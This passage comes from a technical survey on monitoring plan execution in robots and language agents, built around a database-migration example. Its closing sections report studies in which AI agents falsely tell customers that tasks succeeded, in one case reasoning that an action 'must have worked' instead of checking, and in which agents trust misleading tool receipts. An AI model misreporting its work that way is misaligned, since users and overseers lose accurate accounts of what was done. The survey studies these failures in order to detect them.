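They also compiled the conditions into a decision diagram, which looks up the next action in one pass. Even for a plan with a single order, this was 2 to 17 times faster than testing the conditions one by one, with a mean of 6. This sometimes saved only milliseconds, which matters to a football robot but not to an agent waiting for a database. Allowing more orders makes the list of conditions longer. If *k* steps can run in any order, there are 2^*k* − 1 conditions, so three steps give 7 and fifteen give 32,767. Muise and colleagues found the list unwieldy beyond fifteen steps.

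### Still valid, but no longer the best

John's taxi shows that a plan can still work after a better one becomes available. SIPE detects this only if it has recorded the relevant assumption. Fritz and McIlraith addressed the general problem for plans whose steps have costs. Their motivating application was robot football, where a robot may observe the game ten times a second and must decide each time whether to keep its plan.

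One of their examples is a buyer who can drive to either of two markets. Suppose the round trip to Market 1 costs 10 and goods there cost 5 each, while the trip to Market 2 costs 30 and goods cost 4 each. For *r* items, the totals are 10 + 5*r* and 30 + 4*r*, so Market 1 is cheaper for orders of fewer than 20 items. If the order grows from 10 items to 25, driving to Market 1 will still succeed, but Market 2 is now cheaper. A price change at a third market that the planner never considered affects neither formula, so the monitor ignores it.

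To detect such changes, the planner keeps the unfinished alternatives from its search. It annotates each step of the chosen plan with the regressed goal and with formulas that express the cost of the remaining plan and of each alternative in terms of the current situation. Each alternative also has conditions that determine whether it is possible. After a surprise, the monitor recalculates only the formulas and conditions that involve a changed fact. If an alternative is now possible and appears to have a lower cost, the agent replans.

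Fritz and McIlraith tested this on nine problems about buying goods at markets. They multiplied one number at a time by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, or switched a fact between true and false, which gave 2,574 cases. The monitor was on average 209 times faster than replanning from scratch, and it was slower in only 8 cases. On two scheduling problems from another domain, it was on average 140 times faster. In 545 of the market cases, the change affected nothing in the annotations, so the monitor had nothing to recalculate.

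The monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best in 1,785 of the market cases, or 69%. The plan had become invalid in 105. In the other 684, the monitor triggered replanning because an alternative looked better, but in 340 of these, about half, the planner returned the old plan. These false alarms arise because the monitor compares the plan with unfinished alternatives, whose estimated costs may turn out to be too low. However, the monitor never confirms a plan that has stopped being the best, provided that its model is right.

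The speed-up is weak evidence about language agents, which plan differently. The 69% also depends on how the researchers chose the changes. But a language agent's monitor would still need the alternatives and a way to tell which is better. An agent that wrote down one plan for the migration and never considered a direct copy has nothing to compare that plan with when the firewall opens.

### Four kinds of expectation

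These monitors differ in what they expect to be true at a given moment. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares several kinds of expectation, and the four main ones would lead to different checks just before the load.

| Expectation | Facts to check before the load | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last effects and next preconditions | F exists; new database exists | Misses a withdrawn authorisation |
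| Full predicted state | These two; deletion authorised; old database readable; everything else in the model | Raises alarms about changes that no longer matter |
| Accumulated effects of past steps | F exists | Misses the loss of the new database or the authorisation |
| Regressed goal | F exists; new database exists; deletion authorised | Misses harm that doesn't block the plan |

An agent that checks only the effects of its last action and the preconditions of its next one can also fail to notice that earlier work has been undone. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to switch on several beacons. If an opponent switches one off after the agent has moved on, the agent doesn't notice, because no later step depends on that beacon, and it finishes its plan without reaching its goal. An agent using any of the other three kinds of expectation would notice. But one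 that checks the full predicted state would also react to mud that is nowhere near its route, and it has to observe more than agents using the other kinds.

Accumulated effects are useful when the agent plans as it goes or when nobody has stated the goal formally. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that accumulated effects guarantee the goal by the time the agent finishes, but the agent may not finish. *Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* tested different kinds of expectations in 200 trials with a simulated rover that had to light three beacons. At each time step there was a 2% chance of damage, which made the rover use more fuel until it repaired itself and could also make it lose the separate fuel for the beacons. With accumulated effects alone, 27% of trials failed because the rover tried to light beacons without the fuel.

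With the regressed goal, the rover always completed its plan but used the most fuel. It did not detect the damage until it had too little fuel left for the plan. In the migration, an export that severely slows the company's website would likewise leave every kernel true. The monitor would detect the slowdown only if the model included the website's speed and the monitor compared it with a prediction.

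The rover did best with a combination of accumulated effects and regression, which the researchers call Goldilocks expectations. It completed its plans and used the least fuel. In the 2019 version, when the plan is known but the goal isn't, the agent regresses everything the plan will have achieved by the end. For the migration, that includes the existence of F. The monitor would therefore keep protecting F after the load, because nothing in the plan indicates that the file was needed only for an intermediate step.

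### Agents without a written plan

A language agent that decides on one call at a time has no sequence of steps to regress through. Even agents that plan ahead usually lack part of what regression needs. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) points out that they tend to plan a sequence of actions without the states those actions should produce, and that nothing certifies each step. The paper proposes plans made of conditions that the agent can check against its observations. An agent may also lack a goal it can test. In the setting of *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026), only the environment can test whether the agent has reached the goal. The agent has to judge from the text of its instructions and its observations whether its current subgoal is relevant and feasible.

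Some recent systems supply part of the structure needed to make this distinction. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), an agent that plans for a robot writes down the expected outcomes of each skill and by default stops the sequence if any is more likely false than true. This catches failures early, but the sequence stops whether or not a later step needs the outcome, and the agent then has to work out whether the failure matters. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) finds a plan by searching through a model of the available actions, keeps the remaining steps explicit and checks an action's preconditions before each call. With the action model and the remaining steps, a monitor could use regression to also check the facts that later steps need.

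An agent without such a model could still state what each step needs, what it makes true and which later step or part of the goal uses the result. It would have to update these statements whenever it changed its plan, which matters because agents often depart from the plans they declare, as Oota and colleagues found.

The agent must specify the goal as carefully as the steps. If it writes the goal as only "old database removed" and gives authorisation as the only precondition of the deletion, kernel 3 contains only "deletion authorised". That condition is true from the start, so under the PLANEX rule the agent would delete the old database before exporting anything. Adding "records loaded" to either the goal or the preconditions of the deletion would prevent this.

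## Syntactic and semantic monitoring

The monitors described so far check facts included in a model of the plan's actions. A monitor that also uses knowledge about the objects involved can check more. For example, the model might list only one effect of the action "enter the office", that the robot is in the office. If the robot also has information about what offices usually contain, it can look for a desk to check whether it is in one.

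The contrast between syntactic and semantic monitoring has no standard definition. *Monitoring the execution of robot plans using semantic knowledge* (Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti, 2008) uses "semantic" for general knowledge about the robot's domain, from which the robot derives expectations that its plan leaves implicit. *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics* (Konečný, Stock and colleagues, 2014) uses the word more broadly, applying it even to the ordinary preconditions and effects that a planner already has. In this section, syntactic monitoring means matching observations against only the conditions written in the action model, while semantic monitoring also checks conditions inferred from background knowledge. Both differ from a schema check, which looks only at the form of a call.

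In the database migration, the three tests would treat the call `delete_database(name="customers_old")` as follows.

| Test | What it checks | A problem it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | The tool exists and the name is a piece of text | A misspelt tool name |
| Syntactic monitoring | Records loaded; deletion authorised | A withdrawn authorisation |
| Semantic monitoring | The same two facts, and whether the database looks like one that is out of use | A web shop that still writes orders to it |

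The migration's action model doesn't include the condition "no program still uses the old database". But anyone who knows what databases are for would hesitate to delete one that received an order a minute ago, because it is probably still in use. If the company later adds this condition to the action model, checking it becomes syntactic monitoring. The distinction depends on where a condition comes from, so the same query to the same database can be either semantic or syntactic monitoring.

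### What an office should contain

A robot often can't observe the effect it most needs to confirm. Suppose a robot has to enter room 5, which is an office on its map. Its wheels slip in the corridor, and it enters a kitchen one door too early. It still estimates that it is in room 5, so a monitor that relies on that estimate detects no error.

A robot can use the objects it sees as an independent check, verifying indirectly that it has reached the intended room. Konečný and colleagues give the example of a living room, which typically has a television but no washing machine.

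Bouguerra and colleagues built two versions of their method. One assumes that actions have definite effects and that sensors are reliable. It uses LOOM, a knowledge representation system based on description logic, which is a family of logics for defining kinds of things and the relations between them. A simplified description of an office could be

Office ⊑ Room ⊓ (≥ 1 contains.Desk) ⊓ (≥ 1 contains.Chair) ⊓ (≤ 0 contains.Oven).

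This means that every office is a room with at least one desk, at least one chair and no oven. The map labels room 5 as an office. A reasoning program derives from these two statements that room 5 contains a desk and a chair but no oven. If the robot is in room 5, it should therefore see a desk and a chair but no oven. The robot looks around, adds the objects it recognises to its knowledge base, and compares them with what the program derived.

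The description of an office isn't tied to any particular action, so it applies whether the robot enters to deliver a parcel or to empty the bin. If someone defines "staff office" as a kind of office, staff offices inherit the same expectations. To get the same result with a STRIPS action model, the programmer would have to add the furniture to the effects of every action that can take the robot into an office, even though the furniture is there before the robot enters.

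### Violated or unknown

Description logics normally treat a fact as unknown if the program can neither prove nor refute it, unlike the planning models described earlier, which treat unlisted facts as false. A monitor needs "unknown" as a third value because a robot rarely sees a whole room at once.

Suppose the robot's first picture covers half of the room and shows one chair. The robot then turns around and sees neither a desk nor an oven in the other half.

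| Expectation | After half the room | After the whole room |
|---|---|---|
| At least one chair | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| At least one desk | Unknown | Violated |
| No oven | Unknown | Satisfied |

An oven in the first picture would have violated the last expectation immediately. The robot can confirm that a room contains an object by seeing it once, but it has to search the whole room to confirm that the object is absent, so it must also record when it has finished searching. Otherwise, a missing desk would stay "unknown" forever.

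Language agents face the same problem when a tool returns only part of an answer. Before the load, an agent might list the company's databases and receive only the first 50 names, which don't include the new database. If it treats the missing name as proof that the database doesn't exist, it may create a second one and load the records there. The agent should treat the database's existence as unknown until it has read the whole list, and even then its account may lack permission to see every database.

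When the robot can't tell whether an important expectation holds, it can plan how to find out. The goal of this extra plan is to know whether the room has a desk, and its actions include driving around a filing cabinet and turning the camera. The plan has to branch because the robot can't know in advance what it will see. If it finds a desk, it returns to its original task; otherwise, it may have to go back to the corridor and work out where it is.

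### When the camera may be wrong

Vision software sometimes misses a desk or mistakes a table for one. The second version of the method by Bouguerra and colleagues is probabilistic and allows for uncertainty about the effects of actions, sensor readings and the state of the world. They tested both versions in simulation and on real robots.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a monitor can weigh the evidence when it doesn't detect a desk. Suppose the robot reaches the intended office 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in a kitchen, and that 95% of offices and 5% of kitchens have a desk. The vision software reports a desk in 80% of the rooms that have one and in 5% of the rooms that don't.

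The robot looks and the software reports no desk. In an office, the probability of that is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.2375. In a kitchen it is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9125. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is in the office is now

(0.9 × 0.2375) / (0.9 × 0.2375 + 0.1 × 0.9125) ≈ 0.70.

The robot is probably still in the right place, but this is less certain than before. Suppose that the software now also reports an oven, that 1% of offices and 95% of kitchens have one, and that the software detects ovens as reliably as desks. If desks and ovens occur independently within each kind of room, the probability that the robot is in the office drops to 15%.

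Seeing a chair is weak evidence of which room the robot is in, because chairs are common in both kinds of room. If 95% of offices and 80% of kitchens have one, a reported chair would have raised the probability of an office from the initial 90% to only 91%. The same calculation helps the robot choose where to look next. If the software has reported no desk, looking for one again from a different angle would be more informative than looking for another chair. The second look would raise the probability of an office from 70% to 96% if it found a desk and lower it to 47% if it didn't, provided that the software's errors from the two angles are independent.

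A language agent can choose its queries in the same way. Suppose it has to distinguish the test load in the earlier example from the real data. Checking the date of the newest customer record would help much more than checking for a name column, which test tables also have, because a company with three million customers probably gained some this week. A total of exactly 1,000,000 records would also be a warning, pointing to the export tool's row limit. Language models can draw on many such facts about data, and may be able to propose conditions that the author of the action model forgot.

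### Conditions that must hold for a while

Furniture checks compare the state at one moment with what should be true then, but some conditions cover a period of time. While the load is running, for example, F must not change, and the number of records in the new database should keep rising.

Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, monitored conditions of this kind on unmanned helicopters. Their aircraft was a modified Yamaha, 3.6 metres long, with three onboard computers. In their main scenario, several aircraft search for injured people after a tsunami and then deliver medical supplies and food. The researchers used real flights and simulations that included the aircraft's hardware.

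They wrote the conditions in a temporal logic, which can express "always", "until" and "within a certain time". The monitor tests them by progression, which means that as each new state arrives, it works out what later states must still satisfy.

- For "always *p*", if *p* is true now, the monitor keeps "always *p*" for the next state. If *p* is false, the condition is violated.
- For "*p* within *k* minutes", if *p* is true now, the condition is satisfied. Otherwise the monitor keeps "*p* within *k* − 1 minutes", and if *k* is already 0, the condition is violated.

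For example, a rule might require that, while a load is running, new records always arrive within five minutes. If the connection stalls, the monitor updates the condition as the time left counts down, and raises an alarm when it reaches zero. The monitor doesn't have to store the history of the load, because the updated condition contains all the information it needs. PLANEX would not detect the stall until the load tool returned.

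Doherty and colleagues used a planner based on the same logic, so their system can extract some conditions from a plan automatically. A programmer can also write conditions by hand. Either way, the conditions are explicit, and checking them is syntactic monitoring with a richer language. Background knowledge can also supply temporal conditions, such as the expectation that a healthy load makes steady progress.

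A temporal monitor needs a steady supply of states. On the helicopters, a separate program called DyKnow combines data streams from many sources into states the logic can use. Other parts of the system can specify how much delay they accept and how DyKnow should fill in missing values. Its inputs may be sensor readings or a series of database queries, and a harness could use similar queries to supply a language agent's monitor. If the harness checks F only once a minute, however, another process could replace the file and put it back between checks. Checking the file's last-modified time would usually reveal this, because one reading covers the whole interval since the previous check.

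### A separate model of execution

Konečný and colleagues addressed knowledge about how a particular robot carries out an action. Their example is a robot waiter fetching a mug from a counter. The planner needs only the fact that picking up a mug results in holding it. The robot's cameras and gripper determine whether and when it can detect that it is holding the mug. The researchers put this robot-specific knowledge in an execution model, separate from the planner, so that a different robot could use the same planner with another execution model.

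The model adds timing to each precondition and effect. "Holding the mug" must begin while the robot is picking up the mug and continue after that action ends. The robot may have trouble seeing the mug in its hand, but if the gripper can't close fully, it must be holding something. The timing lets the monitor distinguish two failures. If "holding" never begins, the mug has slipped away and is still on the counter. If it begins but stops before the action ends, the robot has lifted the mug and dropped it. A monitor that checked the effect only at the end would find an empty gripper in both cases.

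The monitor uses these relations to calculate the earliest and latest time at which it should observe each fact, and it treats an observation outside that period as a failure. Detecting results that arrive too early would be useful in the migration. If loading three million records normally takes two hours and the tool reports success after two seconds, something has probably gone wrong.

A model can specify the timing of an action's effects strictly or loosely. If it allows an effect to appear at any time after the action, it tolerates every delay but makes failures hard to detect. Konečný and colleagues made the model strict for driving and picking things up, and looser for most other actions. A company would have to make similar choices for its tools. One database service might report a deletion only after the data is gone, while another reports it immediately and removes the data over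 the next ten minutes. The planner can treat the two services alike, but a monitor that queries the second one after five seconds would raise a false alarm.

The third kind of knowledge in the model is about categories. A planner that knows of two mugs on the counter will usually pick one, and the plan fails if somebody has taken that mug away. Konečný and colleagues had the planner use a placeholder for "a mug from this counter", which the robot replaces with any mug it finds when it gets there. In a simulation with two mugs and a vase, this plan could continue with the other mug when the ordinary plan had to stop. The study describes individual cases and gives no failure rates. The simulator also told the robot exactly which object was which, so the experiment could not reveal the mistakes that real vision software would make.

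### The right cup and the right record

Checking that a room is an office doesn't confirm that it is the right office. If the robot enters the office next door, it will find a desk, a chair and no oven, just as it expects of any office, and it will deliver the parcel to the wrong person.

In robotics, anchoring means linking a symbol in a plan to an object in the sensor data. A robot that has to wash "the green cup" searches its camera image for a green cup. If there is exactly one, the robot can link the symbol to it, but if there are two, the description is not specific enough. The robot also has to maintain the link. If it leaves the room and returns to find one green cup in the sink, it has to decide whether this is the cup that was on the table. It can't tell from colour and shape alone if the household owns several identical cups.

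Most objects in software have an identifier, so a language agent that has the right one can keep track of the object more easily than a robot can. The difficulty is finding the identifier for the object a request describes. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) studies cases in which an agent selects the right tool but applies it to the wrong entity, for example by emailing the wrong Alex.

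The researchers wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Some requests had one plausible target, while others involved several people or files with similar names, or a target that depended on a date. A few requests were impossible to resolve without asking the user. Five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted every task with each of six methods, for 1,800 runs.

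Four of the methods pushed the agent to act, giving it either the plain request, a shorter list of tools chosen in one of two ways, or a list of candidate targets. The other two put a gate before the action and let the agent ask a question or postpone the action. In principle, the gate accepts a target only if its score exceeds a threshold and beats the runner-up's score by a required margin. If "the old database" matched `customers_old` with a score of 0.86 and `customers_legacy` with 0.81, a required margin of 0.10 would stop the deletion even though the best score was high. In the experiment, the researchers implemented this rule with structured prompts, without calibrated scores.

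| Method | Correct action | Wrong target | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Tools filtered by relevance | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools filtered by causal need | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| List of candidate targets | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Target preconditions and recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

No run used the wrong tool, so every method would have scored perfectly on an evaluation of tool choice alone. Showing the agent a list of candidates made no difference overall.

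The gates removed every wrong action but also blocked many correct ones. Each method had 300 runs, and the reported rates imply that only 25 of them involved a request that nobody could resolve without asking. The confidence gate held back 205 runs, including 180 in which the request and the available data identified one target. Compared with the plain request, the gate led to 78 fewer wrong actions and 127 fewer correct ones. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only in tasks where a single candidate was plausible from the start.

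The comparison also favours the gates because the other methods were instructed to act even when the request was ambiguous. The same models might have asked sensible questions if their instructions had allowed it. The errors were also concentrated in a few tasks. With the plain request, the agents failed in every run that depended on dates and every run with an unresolvable request, and these made up 65 of the 78 errors. All five models chose the wrong calendar event every time, which may reflect a common weakness or a problem with the wording of those tasks. None of the methods chose a wrong target in tasks with several versions of a document, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records, so the gates had no errors of that kind to prevent.

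All of these tasks required a single action. In a longer plan, the agent also has to make sure it checks and acts on the same object. Suppose the company has a test server and a live server, each with databases called `customers_old` and `customers_new`. The agent compares the records on the test server, finds them complete, and then deletes `customers_old` on the live server, where nobody has loaded the records into `customers_new`. "Records loaded" was true only on the test server. The fact needs to include the server and a non-reusable identifier for each database, and the deletion has to specify the same server and the identifier recorded for `customers_old`.

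### Offices without desks

Semantic monitoring can fail because most background knowledge is only typically true. Some offices have no desk because the staff work at high tables or because someone is about to move in, but the description-logic definition above requires every office to have one. If the map lists such a room as an office, the robot will search it completely, find no desk, and conclude that it is in the wrong place. The value "unknown" doesn't help, since the robot has already seen the whole room.

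A monitor that uses probabilities can allow for exceptions, but its false alarms can still outnumber the real ones. Suppose the camera is perfect and the other numbers are unchanged, with 5% of offices having no desk and the robot entering a kitchen by mistake 10% of the time. About a third of all missing desks will then be false alarms. If the robot improves and makes this mistake only 1% of the time, the share rises to 84%. An unusual observation is therefore weaker evidence of an error when the agent makes fewer errors.

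Adding more expectations of the same quality makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor tests 20 expectations, each with an independent 5% chance of failing for an innocent reason, at least one will fail in 64% of cases where nothing is wrong. Combining the evidence instead of reacting to each failure helps, but only if the monitor accounts for common causes. For example, an office that is empty between tenants has neither a desk nor a chair, and a monitor that treats the two absences as independent evidence will overestimate the probability that the room is a kitchen.

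The objection is much weaker for conditions that follow from what a task means. A complete copy of a database has no fewer records than the original had when the copy was made. If the new database is two million records short, it cannot be a complete copy, even an unusual one, so the agent can safely refuse to delete the old one. The age of the newest record is weaker evidence, because the company may have stopped accepting customers last month. If the newest record is old, the agent should only look further or ask.

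Automatic repair needs particular care when an expectation describes only what is typically true. Konečný and colleagues mention a system by Galindo and Saffiotti (2013) in which a robot that finds milk on a table infers that milk belongs in the fridge and adopts the goal of moving it there. This works well for milk, but a robot that treated every violated expectation this way would bring a desk into an office whose occupant had just got rid of one. Similarly, a language agent might restore customer records that the company had deleted at the customers' request.

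Checks based on typical expectations also miss some errors completely. If the test load had been a full copy of last week's customer records, it would have passed almost any test of what a customer database normally looks like. Only a comparison with the old database would have revealed the missing customers.

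## Detecting that an action has failed

If an agent doesn't notice that a step has failed, it starts the next step with a false precondition. Suppose the export in the database migration produces three files, for customers, addresses and orders, and the agent wants to move them into a new folder called `archive`. It sends the command to create the folder, but the connection drops before the command reaches the server. The agent assumes that the folder exists and moves the files one by one. On most Linux servers, moving a file to a name that doesn't belong to a folder renames the file. The customer file therefore becomes `archive`, the address file replaces it, and the order file replaces the address file. None of the moves returns an error, and only the orders are left.

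The agent could have prevented this by listing the directory once after the first command. The agent can repeat the export if the old database still exists, but if it has already deleted the database, the customer and address records are lost.

### How robots detect failures

The monitors described so far compare an action's predicted effects with what the robot observes. A mismatch doesn't always mean that the action has failed. *Model-Based Execution Monitoring* (Bjäreland, 2001) separates benign discrepancies from malignant ones. A gust of wind that pushes an unmanned aircraft slightly off its predicted path is benign, because the aircraft can correct its course with the model it already has. After a malignant discrepancy, the system also has to change its model so that it doesn't recur.

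Control engineers have long detected faults by comparing sensor signals with a model, a method called fault detection and isolation. Isolation means working out which component is at fault. In the simple version that Bjäreland describes, the monitor estimates the current state *x̂* from the sensors and compares it with a reference value *r*. The difference, for example *r* − *x̂*, is the residual. The monitor reports a fault when the residual falls outside the range −*θ* to *θ*, for some threshold *θ*. If a robot should be driving at 1 metre per second and its wheel sensors indicate 0.6, the residual is 0.4, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.2 reports a fault. Most of this work deals with continuous quantities, such as speed or pressure.

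Both methods need a prediction. Pettersson, who surveyed the field in *Execution monitoring in robotics* (2005), also worked on monitors that don't need one. In *Model-Free Execution Monitoring in Behavior-Based Robotics*, Pettersson, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2007) used pattern recognition to classify the behaviour of a mobile robot moving indoors as normal or faulty. Such a monitor might learn, without a model of doors, that a robot turning back and forth in front of a doorway is usually stuck. The thesis *Model-free execution monitoring in behavior-based mobile robotics* reports that a monitor trained in simulation also worked on a real robot in an office. Training in simulation is useful because the robot can fail thousands of times without breaking anything.

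A model-free monitor can detect problems that nobody thought to put in a model, but it has no information about the action's goal. A robot that drives smoothly into the wrong room would look normal to it. So would a load in the migration that took the usual time and wrote at the usual speed but filled the wrong database.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A monitor can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a failure when nothing has gone wrong. Changing the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

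Suppose the agent checks the load by counting the customers in both databases. The company's website keeps accepting customers while the load runs, so even after a successful load the new database is usually 50 to 300 records short. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever more than 100 records are missing, it will reject many successful loads. A threshold of 1,000 prevents these false alarms, but the monitor will then miss a lost batch of 500 records. No threshold works well if a lost batch can be smaller than the number of customers who joined during the load.

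Improving the measurement helps more than adjusting the threshold. If the agent notes when the export began and counts only customers who joined before then, a successful load should have no shortfall, provided nobody has deleted an account in the meantime. The monitor can then raise an alarm if even one record is missing.

False alarms can make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise have completed. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* examines what happens when a critic, a language model that predicts failures, interrupts an agent. Interruptions can also rescue runs that were going to fail. On tasks that the agents usually completed, intervening lowered the success rate by 0 to 26 percentage points. On ALFWorld, a benchmark on which they usually failed, it raised the success rate by 2.8 points.

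The same monitor can help or harm an agent, depending on how often runs would fail without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor detects and interrupts 80% of failing runs but also interrupts 10% of good ones. Interruption rescues 30% of the failing runs it stops and ruins half of the good ones. If 60% of runs would fail without the monitor, it saves 14.4% of all runs and ruins 2%. If only 10% would fail, it saves 2.4% and ruins 4.5%, so the agent does better without it. The paper recommends a pilot of 50 tasks to estimate which case applies before switching the monitor on.

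### Robots that check with a vision-language model

A robot's camera records the result of an action, but a program still has to interpret the image. Some recent systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Sliwowski and Lee (2025), in *ConditionNET*, trained one to learn the preconditions and effects of actions from data, so nobody has to write them by hand.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, give their model a description of the robot's task and current subtask, with images from before and after the subtask. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers whether the subtask succeeded. It also checks plans before the robot starts.

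Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures from them. In a simulator, they changed one step so that, for example, the gripper failed to close or picked up the wrong object. They couldn't change the actions in recordings of real robots, so they altered the instruction until it no longer matched the images, or replaced the final image with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. This gave them more than 36,000 examples for training and testing, balanced between successes and failures. They then compared the trained model with GPT-4o on three sets of real-world images that it hadn't been trained on.

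| Test set | Subtasks judged | GPT-4o correct | Guardian correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 153 | 80% | 86% |
| UR5-Fail | 140 | 77% | 77% |
| RoboVQA | 357 | 79% | 85% |

Guardian has about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the best general models, so matching or beating GPT-4o is a good result. But its lead on RoboFail is about nine subtasks, and GPT-4o was already an old model by then. On UR5-Fail, which the researchers recorded while a robot arm carried out tasks on its own, Guardian was wrong in almost a quarter of cases.

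These percentages combine missed failures with false alarms. Suppose Guardian correctly classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and 5% of a robot's subtasks fail. In 1,000 subtasks, it would detect about 39 of the 50 failures and raise about 219 false alarms. That many false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm only makes the robot grasp a cup again. Pacaud and colleagues report that adding Guardian to an existing robot system raised its success rate in simulation and on a real robot.

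In *Code-as-Monitor*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4o write a program that does the checking, instead of asking the model about each image. In one example, a robot has to carry a pan with a lobster in it to the stove. GPT-4o first lists what must stay true on the way, such as the pan being level and the lobster being in it, and what must be true at the end. Other models find the relevant objects in the images and reduce them to a few points in space. GPT-4o then writes code that calculates angles and distances from these points, and a tracking program keeps their positions up to date.

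If a robot is carrying a lobster in a pan, the code might stop it when the pan tilts by more than 15°, so that the lobster doesn't slide out. The code can also measure the distance between the lobster and the pan to detect that the lobster is already gone. Under severe disturbances, the system had a 28.7% higher success rate than the methods it was compared with and took 31.8% less time. It is fast because GPT-4o doesn't have to process every frame.

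The threshold also appears in the code as a number, so an engineer can read and change it. A language agent could similarly write the comparison query for the two databases once, before the load, and have the harness run it afterwards.

### The record and the world

A language agent's record contains only its calls and the messages that the tools returned, so it can differ from the actual state of the world. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when it does.

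One of the two benchmarks, AgentCE-Bench, has an agent fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or venue in each square. The agent queries tools to find out what belongs in a square and then commits a value. In 1,074 of 1,350 episodes, the agent declared that it was done. In 393 of these, or 37%, the grid contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set.

In these 393 cases the tools worked correctly. The agent chose a wrong value, the tool wrote it, and the receipt correctly reported the write. Reading the square back would have shown the agent the value it had just written. To detect the error, it would have had to compare that value with what the task required. Reading back is useful when a write may have failed. On the second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents operate apps such as email and payments, it would have found no failed writes, because all 72 successful writes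 in the original runs had actually changed the database.

In their first experiment, the researchers took 319 AgentCE-Bench episodes in which an agent had committed a wrong value, and froze each one about two-thirds of the way through. They left the wrong value in the world but edited the history, and had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each continue every episode from four versions of the history, for a total of 2,552 continuations. The researchers measured recovery, the share of the next few unsolved squares (usually three) that were correct at the end.

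| History that the model received | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note about the error | 65.8% |
| Wrong action rewritten as a correct one | 43.7% |

The truthful note identified the wrong action, gave the correct value and stated that the wrong value was still in place. It raised recovery by 15 points over the empty note of the same length. The rewritten history contained the same correct value but showed it as if the agent had already entered it, which lowered recovery by 6 points compared with the original history. If the models had simply copied any correct value they saw, the rewritten history would have raised recovery.

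One explanation for the loss is that a model uses the record to see what work is left, and doesn't return to a square that appears finished. This can't explain all of the loss, because about two-thirds of it was on squares that the rewritten action didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part. Most of the gain from the truthful note, by contrast, was on the square it named.

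The note and the rewritten action also differed in ways other than whether they were true. The note came in a message from the user and made clear that something still needed fixing. Studies of older models have found that they catch errors more readily when the errors appear to be someone else's. The experiment could have separated these influences by including a false note and a truthful rewrite, but it had neither.

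Knowing about an error was not enough to fix it. In a separate set of runs, a note that identified the wrong value but not the right one had no clear effect on recovery overall, while a note with only the right value raised recovery by almost 12 points. Detecting a failed load in the migration is more useful, because the agent can load the file again without knowing what every record should contain.

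The second experiment varied the actual state of the database as well as the record. The researchers froze AppWorld runs from 65 families of tasks just after the agent had written to a database. They then set the database to its state before or after the write, and independently gave the model continuing the run a receipt reporting success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the task at the following rates under the four combinations.

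| Receipt | Effect absent from the database | Effect present |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the models did better with the true receipt. A false report of success lowered performance by 17 points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. If the models had always checked the database, the receipt should have made no difference. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models. For seven of the eight models, a success receipt helped more when it was true than when it was false, though the evidence for one of these, GPT-5, was weaker. The result for GPT-4o mini was unclear.

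After a false report of success, the models sent the same request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the report was true. They may have detected that something was missing, or repeated the request for another reason. Claude Sonnet 5 relied heavily on reports of failure. In tasks where the write had added a row, it added an identical second row in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 19% and 11%.

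The wording of the receipts may explain part of this. The failure receipt was explicit that no data had changed, whereas the success receipt was the app's normal response, such as a confirmation with an identifier. Real tools can be just as misleading. For example, if the load finishes but the connection drops before the tool can report it, the agent may receive an error, retry, and load every customer twice.

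These experiments don't show how often such mismatches occur in practice, because the researchers chose the episodes and, on AppWorld, created the mismatches themselves. But the results are relevant to any harness that shortens or tidies an agent's history. If a summary turns "the load failed twice and then seemed to work" into "records loaded", the agent loses its best reason to check before the deletion.

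### False claims of success

An agent's final message can also tell the user that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows otherwise. Advani (2026) calls this "false success" in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund.

Advani analysed 9,876 runs by models from eight families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In their closing messages, they claimed success in 616 of these failures (36%) and admitted the failure or handed the customer over in 44%. The rest were ambiguous. A program sorted the messages by looking for typical phrases, and its labels matched human labels in 91.5% of the 200 cases that Advani checked. The share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79%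 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking.

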